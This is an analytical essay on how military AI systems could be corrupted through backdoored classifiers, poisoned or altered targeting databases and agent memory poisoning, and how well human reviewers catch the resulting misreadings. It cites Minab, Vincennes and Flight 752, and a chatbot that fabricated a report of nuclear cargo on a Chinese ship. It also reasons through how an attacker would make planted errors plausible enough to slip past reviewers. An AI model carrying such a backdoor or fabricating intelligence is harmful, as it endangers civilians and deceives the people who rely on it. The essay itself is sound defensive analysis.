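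Requiring two models to agree creates work for people even when neither model is corrupt. If each is right on 97 tracks in 100, they can disagree on as many as six, so at 5,000 tracks a day people could have 300 disagreements to settle. If the system raises an alarm only when both models classify an aircraft as hostile, one backdoored model can't cause a false alarm alone, but it can hide a real bomber. Letting either model raise the alarm prevents that, but one backdoored model can then report an airliner as hostile. No single rule protects against both errors, so it makes sense to require agreement before firing but to issue a warning when either model classifies an aircraft as hostile.

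Buying models from two suppliers doesn't guarantee that the models are independent, since both suppliers may train on the same public archives. An air force would do better to have separate teams train its models on separate recordings, and better still to have each model use a different kind of sensor.

Altered records are the largest gap. Every scanner that TrojAI tested would pass a sound model that reads a false database. Reese and colleagues mention the MINJA attack, in which researchers planted harmful records in an AI agent's memory just by conversing with it, without permission to edit anything. Defending a targeting database against such attacks is mostly ordinary record-keeping: limiting who and what can write to it, having a second person approve important changes, and comparing entries with a source that doesn't copy from the database.

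### What governments require and fund

Official advice already covers much of this. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber agency CISA published *AI Data Security* with their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *AI Data Security* recommends tracking where data came from, checking hashes, signing data and later changes to them, and watching for poisoned material in datasets collected from the web. It applies to training data and to data that systems use in operation, including data they consult. Organisations are not required to follow it.

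The US defence authorisation act that Congress passed in December 2025 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for its AI systems, covering threats such as tampering with models and attacks through suppliers. It also calls for AI contractors to face security requirements that address data poisoning. A Pentagon team has until June 2027 to devise a standard way of assessing models. These provisions do not require the military to scan every model for backdoors, and such a rule might waste a lot of effort, given TrojAI's false alarms. Requiring the military to keep signed copies and complete change logs would be cheaper and would help with both poisoned models and altered records.

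Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team, or use a certification body, to attack AI systems before anyone relies on them. DARPA's SABER programme is meant to do this for the Pentagon. TrojAI has ended, which its final report says feels too soon. Other programmes at IARPA and DARPA are meant to continue the work.

The Pentagon has cut staff at the office that oversees its operational testing. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 people to about 45 and end its contractor support, which was expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run most tests themselves, but the order left fewer people outside the services to check whether those tests are any good. Checking tests of AI takes specialists. TrojAI's teams had to retune their detectors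 for nearly every new kind of model, and the Pentagon has recently changed suppliers.

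## Would people notice the misreading before acting on it?

If a corrupted system passes its tests, the last safeguard is the person who acts on its output. Governments rely heavily on this person. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons, and in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) sees a growing international consensus behind that rule. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command, which fought the war against Iran. He said that AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information while people made the final decisions about what to attack and when, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* in The New Indian Express.

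People might catch a misreading that a corrupted classifier can't, but they have to doubt the screen first, and experiments suggest that they often don't. An officer who does doubt it, after seeing an airliner marked as hostile, can wait, telephone a civilian air traffic controller, or remember that a flight passes at that hour every Tuesday.

### Experiments with bad advice

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft in pictures as belonging to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was worst among those who knew a little about AI, and levelled off among those who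 knew most. The difficulty of the task, participants' confidence in themselves and the description of the system also affected the results.

That pattern is a concern for the Pentagon, whose strategy calls for giving AI tools to about three million people, most of whom will presumably end up knowing a little about AI. However, the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake.

Professionals have also acted on false warnings. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator, where a warning system falsely reported an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down, although pilots had said that such a message alone would not be enough to justify doing so. About two-thirds later remembered seeing another sign of fire that had not been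 there.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues came close to testing a corrupted system. They gave 27 radiologists 50 breast X-rays to grade, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

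In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, by Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), participants played drone operators who had to tell enemies from civilians after a brief look at pictures. A robot then gave them random advice. When the advice contradicted their answers, participants changed them 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in another. Their answers were correct about 70% of the time before the advice and about 50% afterwards.

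Serving officers may be warier than students and online volunteers. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at two American war colleges and reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 that they did not simply trust military AI. But a survey is weak evidence of what an officer will do with two minutes left to decide, since the pilots in the simulator had described themselves as more careful than they turned out to be.

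Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. An officer who supervises a good classifier is also looking for something rare, because nearly every alarm he checks is correct. If a backdoor doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, he has months to get used to agreeing with it before the backdoor is triggered.

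### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats and paid little attention to false alarms. The British defence ministry's inquiry also found that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed and that the battery was still waiting for its main communications equipment.

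Everybody in the force knew about the Tornado by 2 April, when Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy Hornet that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready" but never ordered them to fire, and the battery launched because it was in automatic mode.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the losses and found that operators had learned to trust the software. It also noted that about 60 Patriot units had operated alongside 41,000 coalition sorties. The radars therefore had millions of chances to misread a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen.

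These cases are the nearest real precedent for the invented airliner. They show that trained crews may fire on a false reading, whatever caused it, when they have about a minute to decide and few other sources of information. They don't show that an enemy could have arranged the false reading. Several ordinary faults had to coincide at the right battery, and a saboteur would have to cause that deliberately. The Patriot's software was also rule-based, so the cases are evidence about crews rather than about learned models.

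### A Chinese ship

A false report that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed this for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii provided information about a ship's cargo manifest. An analyst put this and secret intercepts into a chatbot. The chatbot reached a wrong conclusion, and the analyst used AI again to turn it into a standard intelligence report. Officials who received the report treated it as ordinary intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

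Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source said the report "almost started a war", and another called it "entirely false".

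CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command answered its questions. The summary of an agency report in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while other accounts attribute it to the chatbot. Three senior Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter refers only to a "potential" AI hallucination, meaning a false statement that a model makes up. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

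A person did catch the error, which counts in favour of the human safeguard. But the analyst and everyone who passed the report on missed it, and the public accounts don't explain what made somebody look again. The second use of AI probably made things worse, because readers who might have questioned a chatbot's answer saw a report in the usual format, which looked like the work of people who had checked. One of CNN's sources said that similar fabrications had appeared elsewhere in American intelligence since these tools became common, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Officials also complained of pressure to produce reports faster. Nobody has published a count of the errors that reviewers missed.

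A deliberate version might have been harder to catch. The chatbot's claim apparently had no evidence behind it, so officials found the error when they examined it. An enemy who wanted the boarding to happen could plant a forged manifest where the analyst would collect it. An official who checked the source would then find the nuclear components listed there. To discover the forgery, he would have to ask the port, the shipper or an agent on the dock, which takes longer than opening a file. But the secret intercepts would be much harder to forge, and an analyst who compared them with the manifest might notice that they disagreed.

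### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Semafor's sources blamed human analysts for the error, and later reporting on the Pentagon's inquiry supports that account. According to the same reporting, AI played a part in the failure to catch the error.

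The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials who took part in the inquiry. The Pentagon has withheld the report, and in October its officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

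The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. By 2017, satellite images showed walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the base. A 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed the changes and entered a remark in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official targeting database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. Analysts reviewed the building several more times without correcting its entry, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports.

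Before the war, planners fed the old entry into Maven with other possible targets, and the school emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take staff hours, but Maven cut much of the work to several minutes. The officials said some people at Centcom relied too heavily on the system's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

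Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also weakened another check by dismantling most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, and it did not review the school. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and nobody can be sure that a reviewer would have raised the alarm. If a review took half an hour per target, one person working ten hours a day would need 50 days to review the 1,000 targets of the first 24 hours, and ten people would need five days.

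Two members of Congress have since raised the possibility that the military killed the children on "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot", in a letter to President Trump, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. The evidence doesn't support that either. The false information came from an old database entry, and people approved the strike. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence".

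Minab is the best evidence available on whether people would notice a false record before acting on it. A single wrong entry went uncorrected through a process that normally includes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, although anyone with a commercial satellite image could have seen the playground. Nobody has suggested that an enemy tampered with the entry, but an enemy who planted a false one in the same database might have got the same result.

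But the error in the Minab entry was harder to spot than a forgery would be, because the entry had once been true and reviewers had repeatedly left it unchanged. If an intruder relabeled a school as a barracks in the database a week before the war, older copies of the entry would contradict the new one, and staff who knew the site might remember that it was a school. The inquiry's findings are therefore more useful for judging how an enemy could exploit neglected sites than well-studied ones.

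### More than a signature

One source told CNN that there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire. The phrase "human in the loop" covers everyone from an investigator with a week and access to a satellite to an officer who only clicks "approve". In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli officers had often spent about 20 seconds on each person proposed by the AI system Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied this and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If Abraham's sources were right, the officers' approval was barely a check on Lavender's output.

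Extra reviewers help only if they look at different things. Suppose each of three reviewers would catch half of all misreadings. If they work independently, an error gets past all three one time in eight (0.5³). If the second and third simply trust the first, it gets past them half the time, even though the file shows three approvals.

| What an army adds | When it helps | When it only adds a signature |
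|---|---|---|
| A second reviewer | He opens separate evidence before seeing the first answer | He reads the same screen and knows what his colleague decided |
| More time | The reviewer can call someone or delay the strike | He waits for more output from the same system |
| A legal review | The lawyer can challenge the facts | The lawyer takes the target's description as given |
| A confidence figure | It comes from past results on similar cases | It comes from the model whose output is in doubt |
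| An automated check | It compares the entry with an outside source | It rereads the same database |

To judge whether an alarm is a misreading, staff need to know what share of the system's alarms are false. Suppose one aircraft in 100 near the front is hostile, and a classifier correctly identifies 97% of hostile aircraft and 97% of civilian ones. Out of 10,000 aircraft, it will flag 97 of the 100 hostile ones and also 297 of the 9,900 civilian ones, so only about a quarter of its 394 alarms are genuine. An officer who has heard only that the system is "97% accurate" may fire on an alarm that they would have checked against a second source had they known that about three in four are false.

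Even the right figure is unreliable if the system has been corrupted. The officer can't know whether an aircraft carries the trigger for a backdoor, so the figure protects the airliner only by making him cautious about alarms in general.

In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues found that wrong advice damaged people's judgement more when they saw it before forming their own view. An army could have an analyst describe a building from the imagery alone before showing him the database entry. At Minab, an analyst working this way might have identified the building as a school. This takes extra time on every target, including the great majority that are sound.

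Training seems to help somewhat. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though the training did not remove the risk completely. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. A targeting staff could plant false entries in exercises to estimate how often its reviewers catch them, which commanders now seem unable to do.

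Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some. Specialists have also proposed automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps. A public map would have been a useful check on an old military record, although an enemy can try to alter public maps too. With any of these checks, staff may again expect the software to catch more than it does.

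### When the error is deliberate

Accidental errors are sometimes absurd, as when a vision model in RAND's tests mistook a Jeep for a building. An attacker can avoid absurdity by choosing a lie that the enemy's officers half expect, such as rockets in a warehouse beside a known base, or by picking a night when the crew already expects bombers. Operators who work with a system for months learn to discount its usual mistakes, which might include confusing tractors with armoured vehicles, but a planted error need not resemble any of these.

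An attacker who falsifies one fact has to make it agree with all the others. The backdoor in the invented airliner case changes a single label, so the track on the officer's screen still has an airliner's speed and height. The aircraft may also be following a published route with a flight plan on file, and air traffic controllers may be talking to its crew. To make all this fit the false label, the intruder would have to falsify several systems run by different organisations, and each additional break-in is another chance to get caught. An accidental error can be exposed in the same way, but a deliberate one often gets closer scrutiny because an enemy is likely to want a dramatic result. Officers tend to examine dramatic claims, which may be what saved the Chinese ship.

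Contradictory evidence helps only if someone has time to find it. The officer with two minutes might manage one telephone call. A targeting staff has days or months, but at Minab the evidence was in a tool that the planners' database couldn't read. A careful attacker would therefore probably prefer to falsify what an obscure building is used for rather than the identity of an aircraft. Few people know what happens inside such a building, and no pilot will radio in to contradict the false entry.

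## How many people could be killed, and could a war widen?

No one is publicly known to have died because an enemy corrupted a military AI system. Estimates of the death toll therefore rely on misreadings with other causes, such as a wrong setting, a rushed crew or a training tape. These cases show how many people one false reading can kill once somebody acts on it, but not how often an enemy could cause one.

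### Airliners taken for attackers

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. In his review of the inquiry, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that the ship's Aegis system had tracked the aircraft accurately and had never been advertised as able to identify aircraft types (U.S. Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988).

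The F-14 label probably came from a radio code. Ships can signal an aircraft's equipment to reply with an identifying code, and a sailor received a military code that American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. But his equipment could query only aircraft at a chosen range, which somebody had to adjust by hand as the target moved. He had set it to Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airfield the airliner had just left, so the reply may have come from another aircraft there. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the label.

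Then a sailor wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending. It was climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the captain fired. The captain had less than five minutes to decide, and the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided. Investigators never explained the error. Crowe recommended a display that would show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

Crowe doubted that either mistake changed the outcome. Without the F-14 label, the ship's system would still have listed the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile", and the aircraft was flying straight at the ship without answering radio warnings. Crowe was judging his own navy and put most of the blame on Iran, so he may have been too lenient. But if he was right, an enemy who had planted the label would have changed very little, because the crew already expected an attack.

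Iran's Revolutionary Guards made a similar error on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. One of the Guards' air defence units shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 as it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The unit had recently moved, and its crew had not realigned the equipment. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) reports that this threw the unit's direction readings off by 107 degrees.

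In *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, a Canadian forensic team put the error at 105 degrees and concluded that the crew had probably failed to correct it for about six hours. The airliner was approaching from the southeast, about 135 degrees on a compass. Adding the 105-degree error gives 240 degrees, roughly southwest, the direction of Iraq and of the American forces that Iran expected to retaliate.

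Several safeguards were in place. The military had cleared the flight to depart. The operator reported the target to his command but got no reply, according to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020). The rules then required him to hold fire, but he fired anyway. A military coordination centre had civilian radar data on the flight, but Iran has never shown whether anyone passed it to his unit, according to the Canadian team's *Command and Control Failures*. Iran, which was investigating itself, blamed the operator's mistake in its final report, according to Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021).

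Flight 752 most resembles an attack that corrupts the data a system consults. The radar worked, but one wrong setting rotated the bearing of everything it detected. An intruder who changed such a setting could have caused the same misreading, at least until the crew checked the screen against an aircraft whose position they knew.

A missed threat can be about as deadly. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot's software counted time in tenths of a second, but its stored value for a tenth was slightly too small. After the battery had run for 100 hours, its clock was wrong by about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong part of the sky. According to the US General Accounting Office's *Patriot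 Missile Defense* (1992), corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. NORAD is the joint American and Canadian command that watches for such attacks. American missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Six minutes later, satellites had still not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided not to retaliate. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says a technician had mistakenly put a tape of a training exercise into a live computer.

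The tape had much the same effect as an enemy's forgery would. Its data were false but realistic, because people had written them to resemble a Soviet attack. The error came to light because the tape could change what the screens showed but not what the satellites detected.

In September 1983 the Soviet Union's new early-warning system reported five American missiles, apparently because its satellites mistook sunlight on high cloud for launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he didn't trust the new system. Ground radars couldn't yet confirm or contradict the warning, so he had to rely largely on his own judgement.

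Nobody died in either case, but people recognized the two false alarms for different reasons. Petrov doubted his warning partly because it showed so few missiles, but the 1979 warning showed 1,400. In 1979 a second source contradicted the screens, while Petrov had none that could help in time. An attacker who wanted to fake a nuclear attack would have to show a plausible number of missiles and also falsify or silence the other sensors, which would be far harder than loading a tape. A state that wanted to survive would also have little reason to try this on a nuclear-armed enemy.

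After further false alarms in 1980, Defence Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter to expect another but told him that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The record supports that confidence less than it seems to. If there were four serious false alarms in those years, and each had a 53% chance of leading to a launch, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.47⁴) that none did. The true chance of a launch each time was surely much lower than 53%, but four cases are too few to show how much lower.

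### Alerts and hospitals

False public warnings are fairly common, and hackers have caused some of them. In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel, the group AnonGhost exploited a flaw in an Israeli rocket-alert app and sent some users false messages, including one about a nuclear bomb, according to the security company Group-IB. In June 2022, sirens sounded in Jerusalem and Eilat when there was no attack, and Israeli officials suspected that hackers had got into the loudspeaker systems. One night in April 2017, an intruder set off all 156 emergency sirens in Dallas, and thousands of worried residents called 911.

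The largest false alert was an accident. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. None of these incidents has a documented death toll.

A missing warning could be worse than a false one. In March 2019 hackers set off tornado sirens in two Texas towns in the middle of the night, and officials switched the sirens off just before a severe storm. In November 2025 a ransomware attack disabled CodeRED, a service that many American towns used to send emergency alerts. No deaths are known from either attack. Suppose that 200 people live where a missile lands, and that an alert would reduce each person's chance of dying from 5% to 1%. Suppressing the alert would then cause eight more deaths on average. No public case provides real values for these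 numbers.

Cyberattacks on hospitals have killed people. *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, compared American hospitals hit by ransomware with others. About three in 100 Medicare patients in hospital normally die there, but among those already admitted when an attack began, about four in 100 died. The paper estimated that these attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. This is a statistical estimate, so it doesn't show which patients would have lived without the attacks.

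Attributing a particular death to a cyberattack is harder. In September 2020, an ambulance took a 78-year-old woman to another city because ransomware had disabled systems at Düsseldorf's university hospital, and she died. The press called her the first person killed by a cyberattack, but prosecutors later found too little evidence that the delay had caused her death. A 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests, disrupted several London hospitals. One of the hospital trusts later said that a long wait for a blood test, caused by the attack, was one of the factors that contributed to a patient's death.

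In all these hospital cases the attackers disabled computers, and staff knew it. The evidence on falsified medical data comes from experiments. In *CT-GAN*, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues (2019) used AI to add signs of lung cancer to some scans and remove them from others, and three radiologists then read the scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and missed it in 94% of those with tumours removed. Even after being warned about the tampering, they were fooled by 60% of the additions and 87% of the removals. A doctor treating a real patient would have less reason to suspect tampering than the radiologists had after the warning. The experiment put no patients at risk, and nobody has documented a death from such an attack in a real hospital.

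### A rough estimate

The likely number of deaths from corruption in a campaign is a product of four factors:

deaths = decisions × share misread × share accepted × deaths per error

The share misread includes only errors that the enemy caused. As an invented example, suppose a targeting staff makes 1,000 decisions. The enemy causes a misreading in 0.5% of them, staff accept 80% of those misreadings, and each accepted misreading kills ten people. That gives five misreadings, four of them accepted, and 40 deaths. The table changes one factor at a time.

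| Change | Deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| 13,000 decisions, one for each target that Maven reportedly helped to strike in 38 days | 520 |
| 0.05% misread | 4 |
| 5% misread | 400 |
| 40% accepted | 20 |
| 100% accepted | 50 |
| One death per error | 4 |
| 290 deaths per error, as on Flight 655 | 1,160 |

The formula multiplies its factors, so doubling any of them doubles the total, but some are more uncertain than others. Experiments give some idea of how often people accept bad advice, and that rate can't exceed 100%. Nobody has comparable evidence about how many readings an enemy could corrupt in a real war. If the share misread could be anything from 0.01% to 1%, acceptance from 20% to 100%, and deaths per error from one to 100, then 1,000 decisions could lead to anywhere from 0.02 to 1,000 deaths. That range is too wide to predict a death toll, though the formula is still useful for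 comparing defences.

The formula can also mislead when its factors depend on one another. Suppose four of the five misreadings would kill one person each, and staff accept 90% of such errors. The fifth would kill 46, but because it looks dramatic, staff check it carefully and accept only 20% of errors like it. The expected toll is 4 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 46, or about 13. Putting the averages into the formula (five misreadings, 76% accepted, ten deaths each) gives 38, nearly three times as many. But a dangerous error can look routine. At Minab, the school appeared on the target list as an ordinary military building.

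Discovery also limits the number of deaths. If a strike kills a busload of civilians and the army then stops using the system, the corruption can't cause any more deaths. To kill hundreds of people through separate errors, an attacker would have to corrupt many systems at once, or corrupt one in a way that people didn't recognise even after the first deaths. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that cyberattacks have seldom had broad, lasting effects because attackers struggle to predict results, work within secrecy rules and find enough experts. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to help most with the shortage of experts. An attacker with many capable agents would still have to predict how enemy officers would respond to a false reading.

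### When an average says very little

In missile warning, nearly all of the expected harm could come from one event. Suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance each year that a corrupted warning leads to a nuclear exchange that kills ten million people. The average is 100 deaths a year, similar in scale to the 40 in the example above, but the actual number in any given year would almost certainly be zero, and otherwise ten million. The average would be ten if the chance were one in a million and 1,000 if it were one in 10,000, and no available evidence can distinguish between these probabilities.

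In a chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke set the threshold for a global catastrophe at one million deaths across several regions within a few years. They doubt that swarms of autonomous weapons will reach it soon, because of production limits and costs, and think the combination of AI and nuclear weapons is far more dangerous. Ordinary targeting errors kill far fewer people than that. A misreading would have to set off a much larger chain of decisions to reach the threshold, most of them made by people who knew nothing about the original error.

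Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, concentrate on narrow risks, including interference with the systems that command nuclear forces and warn of attacks. They criticise the many accounts of machines launching missiles by themselves as alarmist and vague. They also admit that any analysis of nuclear war has to be partly abstract, because there are few facts to test it against.

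### How a false reading could widen a war

In a June 2025 paper for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer distinguish three kinds of escalation. It is deliberate when a state intends it, inadvertent when a state doesn't realise that its action will cross a rival's threshold, and accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act. Corrupting an AI system could contribute to all three. A government might deliberately strike first because false intelligence convinced it that an attack was coming. A hacker might alter a satellite feed to hide ordinary missiles, without realising that the enemy also relies on that satellite for nuclear warning. An air-defence battery might fire on the wrong aircraft.

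SIPRI's paper is mainly about AI outside nuclear weapon systems, because armed forces use some of the same equipment for nuclear and conventional war. American early-warning satellites detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. A conventional targeting system that wrongly reported nuclear-armed Iskanders moving into firing positions could therefore alarm a government even if its nuclear forces used no AI.

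The danger depends on how a state plans to use its nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia can launch missiles within minutes of a warning, and either country's leader can order a launch alone. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so the six minutes NORAD needed to disprove a false warning with satellite data in 1979 would be a fifth of the time available. China and India have promised not to use nuclear weapons first and typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which gives their leaders more time to discover that a warning is false.

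The broadest treatment of attacks on AI is RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, which RAND Europe published in September 2026. Strategic stability, as RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026) defines it, is a condition in which no state thinks it can gain a decisive advantage through force. The team analysed five scenarios and reached five conclusions:

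- If others think British AI is vulnerable, British defence becomes less credible to both enemies and allies.
- Attacks on AI may favour the side that strikes first.
- States may struggle to tell an attack from a malfunction, or to identify the attacker, and this can cause miscalculation and mistrust.
- Groups other than states can also get the technology, which makes attackers harder to identify.
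- Where conventional and nuclear forces share communications, an attack on one may accidentally affect the other.

Scenarios can show how a crisis might develop, but not how likely it is. The conclusion that corruption favours the attacker seems the weakest, because an attacker often can't test the corruption on the enemy's live system. A cautious government therefore wouldn't start a war that depended on it working, though a government that overestimated its hackers might. The conclusion about credibility is stronger, because allies who merely suspect that Britain's targeting data are corrupt may refuse to act on them.

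The Atlantic Council study predicts that escalation will depend on the damage and casualties an attack causes, regardless of AI's role in it. Participants in its workshop considered an imaginary attack by many AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region and ranked possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. They most preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, which includes jamming, followed by physical strikes, then cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered it politically unacceptable for NATO to explode a nuclear weapon to disable the drones' electronics.

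The drones in that exercise were working as their owners intended, so the ranking doesn't show how NATO would respond if it found that someone had corrupted its software. It does suggest that officials wouldn't automatically see a cyberattack as a milder response than a missile strike. That might surprise a government that chose to corrupt software because doing so seemed less provocative.

Neither of the airliner disasters widened a war. Iran accused the United States of shooting down Flight 655 deliberately, but accepted a United Nations ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later. Two cases prove little, and both governments had strong reasons to avoid a larger conflict. Still, a deadly misreading doesn't necessarily lead to escalation, even when the victim believes the attack was intentional.

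### Malfunction or attack?

A government that discovers a deadly misreading by its AI system may misjudge the cause. If it mistakes a cyberattack for a malfunction, it repairs the visible fault and leaves the intruder in place. Something similar seems to have happened at Natanz, where Iranian engineers replaced failing centrifuges for months before anyone identified Stuxnet. The government could also mistake a malfunction for an attack and retaliate against an innocent country.

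Syria came close to the second mistake in April 2018. Its air defences fired missiles at night, and state media reported an attack. Syrian officials then called it a false alarm. An unnamed commander in the alliance supporting the Syrian government told journalists that a joint Israeli and American electronic attack had caused it. He gave no public proof, and it is still unclear whether an electronic attack or an ordinary fault was responsible. The incident did not widen the fighting.

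Evidence that suggests an attack can also be weaker than it looks. Suppose 100 serious misreadings occur in a crisis, and an enemy caused two of them. Investigators find an unexplained login in 90% of the enemy's cases, but also in 5% of the others, where staff shared passwords or contractors forgot to record their work. On average, that is 1.8 of the enemy's cases and 4.9 of the others. A government that retaliated whenever it found such a login would be wrong nearly three-quarters of the time.

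Even when investigators find an intruder, they may not know who was behind the attack. A third country could plant a fault and leave false clues, and given RAND's conclusion about non-state groups, the suspects also include criminals and activists. Honest officials also make mistakes early on. Crowe first told the public that Flight 655 had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its usual air corridor. The inquiry found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The Defence Secretary approved the findings almost seven weeks after the shootdown. A government under pressure to retaliate would probably not wait that long, and investigating a corrupted model could take even longer.

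### Which precautions would help

RAND recommends more robust systems, fallback plans, better information sharing with allies, reviews after serious incidents, and training for diplomats as well as engineers. It also wants governments to discuss the problem in international forums and agree with their rivals on red lines and channels of communication. SIPRI's overlapping suggestions include cross-checks between separate systems, training that teaches operators to challenge AI, several layers of human approval before any use of nuclear weapons, and military hotlines. The Atlantic Council wants NATO to diversify its early-warning systems.

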